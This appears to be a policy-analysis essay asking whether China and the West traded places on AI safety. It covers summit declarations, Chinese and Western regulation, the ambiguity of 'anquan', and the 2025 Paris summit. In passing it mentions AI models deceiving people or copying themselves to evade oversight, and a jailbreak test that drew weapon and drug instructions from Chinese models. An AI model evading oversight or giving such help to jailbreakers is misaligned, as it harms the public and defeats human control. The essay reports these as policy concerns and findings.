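# Did China and the West Trade Places on AI Safety After 2024?

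## What the claim says and what "safety" means on each side

The reversal claim is that China and the West exchanged roles on AI safety after 2024, with China taking up an emphasis on the dangers of advanced AI that Western governments had given up. The claim concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on the risks of such models at Bletchley Park, with China among the governments attending. Seoul, Paris and Delhi hosted later summits. American and British officials led the early diplomacy, and many observers saw China as a reluctant guest. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the American and British governments were speaking mostly of innovation and competition, while Chinese leaders were speaking of risk and of keeping AI under human control.

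### A strong and a weak form

In a 2025 opinion article for Time, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse wrote that AI safety "has become a political priority in China". Tse runs Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in China, so he has a stake in the matter. Later that year Nature published an opinion article headlined "China is leading the world in AI governance". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, wrote a rebuttal. In August 2026 New York magazine published *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?*, a report from the World AI Conference, which meets in Shanghai each July. The reporter had the impression that China had become "the default steward of one of humanity's most consequential inventions".

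These writers make different versions of the claim. The strong version is that China now does more for frontier safety than the West does. Frontier safety means work and rules aimed at preventing severe harm from frontier AI, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The weaker version is only that China now talks about these dangers in international forums more than the West does.

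One can accept the weak form and reject the strong one, as the New York reporter nearly does. The reporter wrote that the Trump administration's turn away from cooperation had left a void that China "was happy to fill". The same article calls China's AI regulations "inadequate", saying they deal mainly with harms to consumers, children and businesses and do little about frontier risks.

Evidence for the weak form is easy to find. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collects official Chinese statements, including support for an international institution within the United Nations framework to govern AI. In November 2026, an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.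 In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

A swap also requires both a Western retreat and a Chinese advance. If only the West had moved, China would sound like the leader without having changed its views. Chinese thinking does appear to have changed, but part of that change came too early to fit a swap after 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, described "a significant shift" in how Chinese scientists and officials viewed AI safety, with early signs from about 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general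 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and on technical measures to contain those risks.

### Safety, security and control

Much of the disagreement over the strong form of the claim comes from the Chinese term *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking policymakers usually distinguish the danger that a model causes harm from the danger that an enemy attacks it, and few would include the government's survival in either category. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean any or all of these.

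One large part of *anquan* is content security, which means controlling what AI systems say, above all on politically sensitive subjects. A company cannot legally launch a public model until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content and AI services, accepts its filing. A standard the CAC released in March 2025 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against. Colville, at the China Media Project, points out that violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list.

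Suppose a model refuses to discuss the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but will help a user plan a cyberattack on a hospital. It meets the standard for content security but badly fails the one for frontier safety. A second model that recounts the events of 1989 in full and declines to help with the attack has the opposite result. Meeting one standard does not make a model more likely to meet the other, and a government could spend heavily on content security while neglecting frontier safety.

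The example is realistic. When Colville asked Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave a stock answer about the government's care for all ethnic groups and named no programmes. In separate tests in late 2025, the China Media Project used a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, and obtained accurate instructions for making drugs and weapons from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. One organisation ran these tests about a year ago, and Colville grants that jailbreaks still work on models across the world. But the tests show that strict political filtering can exist alongside weak protection against dangerous help.

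The ambiguity makes some of the evidence for the strong form hard to interpret. Tse mentions that regulators removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, and that the number of technical papers on frontier safety more than doubled in a year. Only the papers are about frontier safety by definition. A reader cannot tell from the number of removed products or new standards whether the regulators were worried about biological weapons, fraud or dissent.

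Specialists disagree about how much the meaning of "safety" has broadened in China. According to the China Media Project, Sheehan argues that "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns, including existential risk. Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, saw "a surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers in a pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville answers that 10 of the 17 signatories also contributed to the CAC's standard, and that the pledge's drafters probably understood "safety" in the same politics-first way. The two readings are partly compatible, since one company can promise to test for catastrophic risks and help write a censorship standard in the same year. The meaning of "safety" in a given document has to be judged from the harms it names and the tests it requires.

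"Control" is similarly ambiguous. The Chinese policy term *kekong*, or controllability, can mean that people control an AI system, that political authorities control it, or that the country does not depend on foreign technology for it. *From innovation to deployment*, an article on China's AI governance, pairs controllability with sovereignty as the principles that guide the state's deployment of AI. So when Xi Jinping says that AI must stay under human control, a Western listener may think he is referring to the risk of humans losing control of AI, while a Chinese official may think he is referring to who should control it.

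Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), sketches how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI: "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". This is a journalist's sketch, not an official plan, but it reflects a real difference. The powers it describes apply to people and networks inside China. They would do little about an AI system with copies running on servers abroad, which is close to what researchers on loss of control fear. Chinese developers in particular release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

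### Two debates on different axes

Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) builds a larger argument on this difference. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological rivalry with China. Lee describes the American debate as one between safety and speed. Its participants ask how fast frontier capabilities should advance relative to people's ability to evaluate and secure them, whether a model could escape human oversight, and how much evidence a developer should need before releasing it. Lee describes the main Chinese debate as one between control and speed. The pressing worry in China is that the spread of AI might weaken the Communist Party's control over information, data and social order, and "speed" refers as much to how fast factories, offices and households adopt AI as to how fast laboratories improve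 it.

Lee's best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, which listed six kinds of AI risk. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) highlights the first, the threat to the security of the political regime. Here Chen described hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts to stir up division. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing development.

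The distinction also fits older evidence. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) traced a contest between control and growth back to 2017, when China's top leaders began to pay close attention to AI. They found that the balance shifts in cycles, depending on how well the leaders think China's technology and economy are doing. If that is right, a period of stern official language may reflect the current point in the cycle, and a weaker economy could make growth the priority again.

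In *How China Thinks About AI*, an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), Sheehan gave one reason the debates took different shapes. Sheehan said that Americans have always thought about AI in terms of AGI, so they read each incident or breakthrough as a sign of how close AGI is, while China's political leaders came to AI as an aid to many industries and weren't expecting it to lead to AGI.

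Lee's axes are a simplification, as Lee concedes. Lee puts the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the control side of China's bureaucracy and the ministries that promote industry on the speed side, but an industry ministry co-issued the rules on labelling AI content. China also has a smaller community that works on frontier risk, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the CAC recognises loss of control and biological risks in its latest governance framework. Lee writes that this community "appears to wield far less institutional authority" than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The caution in "appears" is warranted because outsiders see little of how these bodies bargain.

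If Lee is broadly right, the idea that China and the West traded places is misleading in one respect, because it assumes a single scale from caution to haste. A Chinese government that tightens its control over AI has moved along its own axis and may be no closer to what American or British officials meant by safety in 2023. Lee's axes also explain how, in September 2026, President Trump and Beijing could both reject calls from American AI leaders to slow down while their governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks.

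### Who "the West" is

The other half of the comparison needs care as well, since "the West" covers at least four actors that have not moved together.

- The US federal government is the one that most versions of the claim describe. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the second Trump administration dropped earlier efforts to win global commitments on responsible AI from private companies.
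- US states legislate on their own. By August 2026 California, Illinois and New York had passed laws that require top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?*
- The European Union has a binding AI law, the AI Act, and Perry World House expected it to continue its work on AI responsibility and governance after Washington stopped.
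- The United Kingdom declined, along with the United States, to sign the Paris declaration, but it kept a government institute that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

A finding about the White House is therefore not enough to support a conclusion about the West. The New York article shows how easily the two are confused, since it describes America's "about-face" in the same paragraph that lists the three state laws.

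### Speech, rules and practice

A fair test of the claim must separate what governments say, what their rules require, and what developers and testers do. A swap in what governments say would support only the weak form of the claim. The strong form needs evidence from rules and practice.

Governments can have reasons to talk about a danger besides the danger itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing backed CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that promoting innovation remained the leaders' immediate priority. An official commentary on a CAC safety framework, quoted by the China Media Project, openly states a commercial aim, which is to "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. These motives do not make the concern false, but they would give Beijing reason to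 voice it even if its concern were slight. The absence of loud dissent in China is also weak evidence. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent".

Strict AI rules can have aims other than safety. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says the early ones served to protect existing controls on information. Regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-made content, set strict rules for companion chatbots and begin developing safeguards for AI agents. A defender of the strong form can fairly reply that a state that already makes developers register and test their models could add tests for frontier risks faster than one starting from nothing, though this argument concerns only what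 China could do. A Le Monde editorial, published in Italian by Internazionale as *La Cina cambia le regole dell'ia* (2026), warns against equating authoritarian control with democratic regulation.

Safety in practice depends on companies as much as on law. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast host's account of a visit, cites two independent sources, one of them Concordia AI, that agree that models from OpenAI and Anthropic are the hardest to break, those from Google and xAI are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American lead over China largely disappears. So even where Western practice is ahead, the reason may be the work of two firms rather than any government's policy. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to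 alignment and security once these exist.

Outsiders may also not see everything a laboratory does. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly runs internal tests for frontier risks without publishing the results, so anyone who counts only published evaluations will underestimate what Chinese developers do.

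## 2023 and 2024: the starting positions

The claim that China and the West traded places assumes that Western governments were ahead of China on frontier safety in 2023 and 2024. This is fairly accurate for summit diplomacy and model testing. It is less accurate for law, because Western governments mostly made promises or collected them from companies. Chinese officials were already warning about AI beyond human control before the first summit.

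### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failures of control. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study these risks together and to develop policies suited to each country's circumstances, but the declaration imposed no obligations. They also called for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so Western governments were using this language well before 2025.

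China took no part in the next day's agreement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on how governments and developers should work together on testing. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed it. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. China's absence from that declaration is weak evidence that Beijing had changed its position, since the group had already formed without China.

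China did not join the statement that ministers issued on the second day at Seoul, though 27 countries and the EU did, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The statement was the most specific text of the period. In the version published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals for where to set thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in France.

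Sixteen companies made their own promises at Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit and state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu, so the company list had more Chinese participation than the governments' list. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

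Western governments also created the first AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the Seoul signatories said they would link such institutes in a network. When the United States hosted a meeting of the network in San Francisco later in 2024, it did not invite China, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* in the newsletter Geopolitechs. China had no such institute at the time, but its exclusion makes it harder to assume that China was always absent by choice.

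The institutes relied on companies to give them access to models voluntarily. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access improved later in the year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

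### Few binding rules in the West

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 did create a legal duty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to demand reports from companies developing very powerful models. The text published by the U.S. Government set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above it had to report three things:

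- their training plans and how they protected the training process;
- who held the model's trained parameters and how they guarded them against theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, the reports had to include any tests the company had run for risks involving biological weapons, software attacks, influence over events and self-replication. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to declare it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed in January that the Commerce Department was using these powers.

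The reporting provisions required companies to inform the government, but not to pass a test or obtain permission, so a company could report an alarming result and still release the model. The duty was also easy to undo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which the Commerce Department put forward in September 2024, was only a proposed regulation. President Trump rescinded the order itself on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

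The EU had gone further and passed a statute, the AI Act. It came into force in August 2024, although its duties on developers of general-purpose models would not apply for another year. Britain had no comparable law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a British policy, settled by 2022, of leaving AI to existing regulators and controlling its uses rather than its development. ChatGPT's arrival led the government to found an institute and call a summit, but not to regulate frontier development. A new government promised in 2024 to fill that gap but had not done so by the time the paper was written.

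California came closer when its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control. They could also have been liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, 2024, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*).

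Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He nonetheless wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The veto left the state, where most leading American developers are based, without a frontier safety law. The worry that safety rules would hold back innovation already carried weight in the West while Biden was still president and months before the Paris summit.

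### China's rules and its diplomacy

China had binding rules for generative AI before the Bletchley summit. In July 2023 regulators issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to submit a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The West had no filing system of this kind. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang conclude that the Measures are aimed particularly at risks from content produced by services open to the public. They would not cover a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house.

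Chinese officials had already raised the issue of controlling AI in diplomacy. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries must prevent "risks beyond human control" and keep the ability to press a stop button at critical moments. In the same speech, he accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological progress of others (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*).

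Both themes appeared again in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and proposed a testing system based on levels of risk. But these points take up one paragraph of a long document. Much of the rest concerns sovereignty, equal access to AI for developing countries, open-source sharing, and opposition to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It also calls for a United Nations institution, where developing countries would have more say than at a summit run by Britain.

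American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. Beforehand, a senior American official said the talks would focus on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The two governments' accounts of the talks differ in emphasis. According to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the American side stressed the need for safe and trustworthy systems and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In the Chinese account, which Geopolitechs translated, both sides acknowledged that AI carried risks, and the Chinese delegation called for the United Nations to take the lead and protested against American "restrictions and pressure". RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, took this phrase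 to mean export controls on advanced AI technology.

Geopolitechs reported two years later that some people on the American side had complained privately about the talks. They said the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and policy generalists, and that the discussion never seriously reached frontier risks. The complaint is anonymous and comes from one side. China's delegation did include the CAC and the ministries for science and for industry, and the Americans had brought a grievance of their own. Even so, the two public accounts support the view that the United States wanted to discuss advanced systems, while the restrictions on China's AI sector were a prominent part of China's message.

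### Comparing the documents

Diplomatic meetings give only a partial view of what each country believed. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied texts written for domestic use. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and extracted 430 passages about particular risks or methods of governance. They then rated the agreement between the two countries' documents on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

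Agreement was strong on general aims that most governments would accept: making systems reliable, telling users how they work, consulting a range of interested parties, and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was only moderate on methods closer to frontier safety, such as testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and registering them with the state. It was weak on privacy, legal liability, risk assessments, and disclosing information.

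Siddiqui and colleagues also rated agreement on dangerous capabilities as moderate, but the two countries' approaches differed widely. American developers wrote that they needed to test whether a model could give someone new and substantial help with a weapon. Chinese evaluators had begun to include hazardous chemicals in their tests, but a state-linked institute filed the subject under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. A content security test checks whether a model produces forbidden text, not whether it makes a weapon easier to build than an ordinary internet search would. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a 2024 standard but removed the reference from a later draft. Chinese documents contained some concern about self-replication and loss of human oversight, but American documents discussed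 these far more.

The choice of documents probably makes the United States look more committed to frontier safety than it was. The American company papers came from only three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a large share of the government passages came from Biden's order. The researchers left out state policy, including the dispute over SB 1047. They resolved disagreements over the grades by discussion and did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders. The contrast between the two kinds of test still holds, because it appears in the documents themselves. But the documents date from before the summer of 2024, and Chinese policy changed again in the second half of that year.

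### China's steps in late 2024

The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a wide-ranging reform plan on 18 July 2024 and published it three days later, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). One clause called for a new AI oversight system. In the translation that Siddiqui and colleagues use, the system is meant to ensure the "safety" of AI, whereas Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) has an "AI security supervision system". Both "safety" and "security" are fair translations of *anquan*, and the clause did not specify which meaning the Party intended or which body would do the supervising. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) nevertheless took the decision as proof that the subject had risen quickly on the Party's agenda.

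TC260 was more explicit in September 2024, when it published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The risks it listed included the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a future in which AI systems acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and compete with people for control. This Chinese government-backed text came close to the concerns of the Seoul ministers, whose statement China had not joined four months earlier. But the framework was guidance with no penalties attached, and it listed many other risks, including bias, data leaks and harmful content. TC260 expanded its treatment of frontier risks in later versions.

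In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In December, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their systems and support research on frontier safety. The pledge was voluntary, like the commitments companies had made in Seoul, and much of its content was similar.

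### How wide the gap was

By the end of 2024, Chinese and Western governments differed only modestly in what they said about AI safety. Chinese officials had endorsed human control of AI at the United Nations and acknowledged catastrophic risk at Bletchley, and TC260 had addressed loss of control in writing. Western governments had been making more specific statements for longer. They had also made frontier risk the main subject of their meetings, whereas China usually raised it together with development and access to technology.

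Neither side had much binding law on frontier risk. The West's lead consisted of an American reporting duty that would soon end and a European statute whose relevant duties did not yet apply. China regulated generative AI more heavily than the United States or Britain, but mostly for purposes other than frontier risk. The United States therefore had few binding rules on frontier risk to remove when it later retreated from regulation.

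The West was clearly ahead in safety practice. Britain and the United States had public institutes whose staff tested frontier models, and the leading American developers evaluated their own models for dangerous capabilities and published results. China had begun such tests but had no equivalent institute. The Western lead depended heavily on a few companies and on voluntary arrangements, which a new government could drop without repealing any law.

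## February 2025: the Paris summit

France hosted the third summit in the series on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain did not. Because the statement contained almost nothing about frontier safety, this split is weaker evidence than it seems that China and the West traded places on AI safety.

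### What Seoul had left for Paris

The ministers at Seoul had hoped to bring proposals on thresholds for severe risk to Paris. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described their commitment as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the levels at which risks become severe.

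The ministers' own text was looser than that, and nobody had promised to agree on thresholds by February 2025. But the Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan to set any.

The other work due for Paris went better, though mostly out of public view. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, had led more than a hundred contributors in writing the first full International AI Safety Report, which came out shortly before the summit. Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul had published them. But none presented its framework at the summit itself, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, recalled in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants hastily arranged such presentations in hotels around the city, and that the scientific report was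 discussed in a back room. The international network of AI safety institutes also held its second meeting in Paris, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported.

### What the statement contains

The signatories listed six priorities, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
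- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- steering AI towards good effects on jobs and growth;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

Founding members launched a platform and incubator for AI projects in the public interest. The signatories supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and welcomed another observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use. They described energy use as a new subject for the summits, although the Seoul ministers had already encouraged low-power chips and greener data centres in the text published by the Australian Government.

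The words "safe" and "safety" appear six times in the statement, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, so CSIS overstated the change when it wrote that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The signatories wrote that society can benefit from AI only by "advancing Trust and Safety", and they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on safety. But they used the word "risks" only once, about the integrity of information, and did not mention frontier AI, weapons, cyberattacks, human oversight or loss of control.

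Paris differed most clearly from Bletchley in what the signatories wanted done. In the declaration published by the UK Government, the Bletchley countries gave developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The Paris signatories only noted companies' voluntary commitments and gave developers no responsibilities. Neither text was binding, but a government could have cited the Bletchley text to a reluctant company or a sceptical finance ministry. The Paris text would have been little use for that.

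The change of hosts and format explains part of the difference. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, whereas France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and wanted to attract investment. It was harder for such a large group to agree on anything specific. The French organisers also had firm views. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and that the organisers played down "exaggerated anxieties" about risk.

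American pressure may be one reason the summit statement doesn't mention existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that Washington had insisted the text not refer to existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. The final version refers to the environment and the United Nations several times, so if the report is right, the drafters ignored two of the three demands. They may have left out existential risk to please Washington, or because the French hosts didn't want it either. The text was not a response to what the American vice-president said in Paris. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that officials in Brussels had sent the statement to member governments for adoption by 7 February.

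### Who signed

Press counts of the signatories vary. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives 61 countries, while the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60. The Canadian government's list has 60 names: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Some of the confusion probably comes from the French presidency's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which includes organisations and lists Estonia twice.

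Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed the Paris statement. The United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not. Most of the West signed, including all 27 members of the European Union, Australia and Canada, as did Japan and South Korea. The two countries whose refusal drew attention, the United States and Britain, had the most advanced public institutes for testing frontier models.

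### Vance's speech

Vice-President JD Vance addressed the summit on its second day. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he began by setting aside AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", to talk about "AI opportunity". He then promised to keep American technology the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it good for workers.

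Vance argued that too much regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", and warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His examples were the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to police content, and its data protection law, the GDPR, whose compliance costs had led some small firms to block European users. Neither law deals with severe harm from frontier AI. The examples may be good reasons to dislike European regulation of the internet, but they provide little evidence about whether, say, requiring tests of whether models can help with biological weapons would cost too much.

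Vance next argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". *The Paris AI Summit*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, spells out the reasoning: large companies often call for safety rules, and those rules can keep out competitors. This does happen in regulated industries. The argument fits badly with California's vetoed SB 1047, because some of the largest developers had opposed the bill and it covered only very expensive models. The three scholars added that anyone worried about incumbents should also want vigorous competition enforcement, which they doubted the Trump administration would provide.

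Newspapers most often quoted Vance's line that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He wanted countries to build instead, and described an industry "hungry for reliable power and high-quality semiconductors" while America's friends were closing factories and power stations. This is an argument about priorities, so someone could accept that AI may cause a catastrophe and still agree with Vance that falling behind is worse. But that comparison requires some estimate of both dangers, and Vance based his case on the benefits of speed.

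Vance did regard AI as dangerous in the wrong hands. In Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI software "to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and promised to block such efforts. According to DW, he also told other governments that partnering with authoritarian suppliers "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The audience could easily tell that he meant China, because a month earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable reasoning model, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had fallen by 17 per cent. In this part of the speech, Vance described a danger from a rival state, and his remedy was for other countries to buy American technology.

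Admirers of Vance's speech saw it as a change of direction for every country, and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a rejection of European precaution. But Europe's leaders already largely agreed with its broad emphasis. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for Europe. CSIS noted that Macron's account of a European model for AI left out safety and fundamental rights, on which the EU had built its approach. Macron differed from Vance on law, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

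### Why Britain did not sign

A British government spokesperson said Britain had not signed the declaration because the text did not give enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". When a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision in July, a minister, Twycross (2025), replied by letter in almost the same words. Twycross added that Britain agreed with much of the text, had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and still intended to bring forward AI legislation.

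The complaint about national security is fair, since the signatories didn't mention the subject, but the one about governance is less convincing. Britain had written and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was no clearer about who should govern AI internationally. The Paris signatories at least reaffirmed plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue under the United Nations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

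Many people therefore suspected that London wanted to avoid friction with Washington. Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". But Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with his administration. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the decision both to alignment with the United States and to an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

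All of this evidence is circumstantial, and both explanations could be true. A government that found the text weak on security had even less reason to sign it if signing would isolate its closest ally.

The American reasons are less well documented. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate explanation. According to CSIS, the administration reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections concerns frontier safety.

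### What China did in Paris

Xi Jinping sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, as his special representative. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that Zhang offered to work with other countries to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements". Zhang cited Xi's 2023 governance initiative, called for AI to be developed for good and its benefits shared more widely, and invited foreign developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. In this official account, the closest Zhang came to mentioning safety was "safeguard security". Signing the statement required little of China and brought it a small diplomatic gain, because the signatories named the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of the next milestones for international work on AI.

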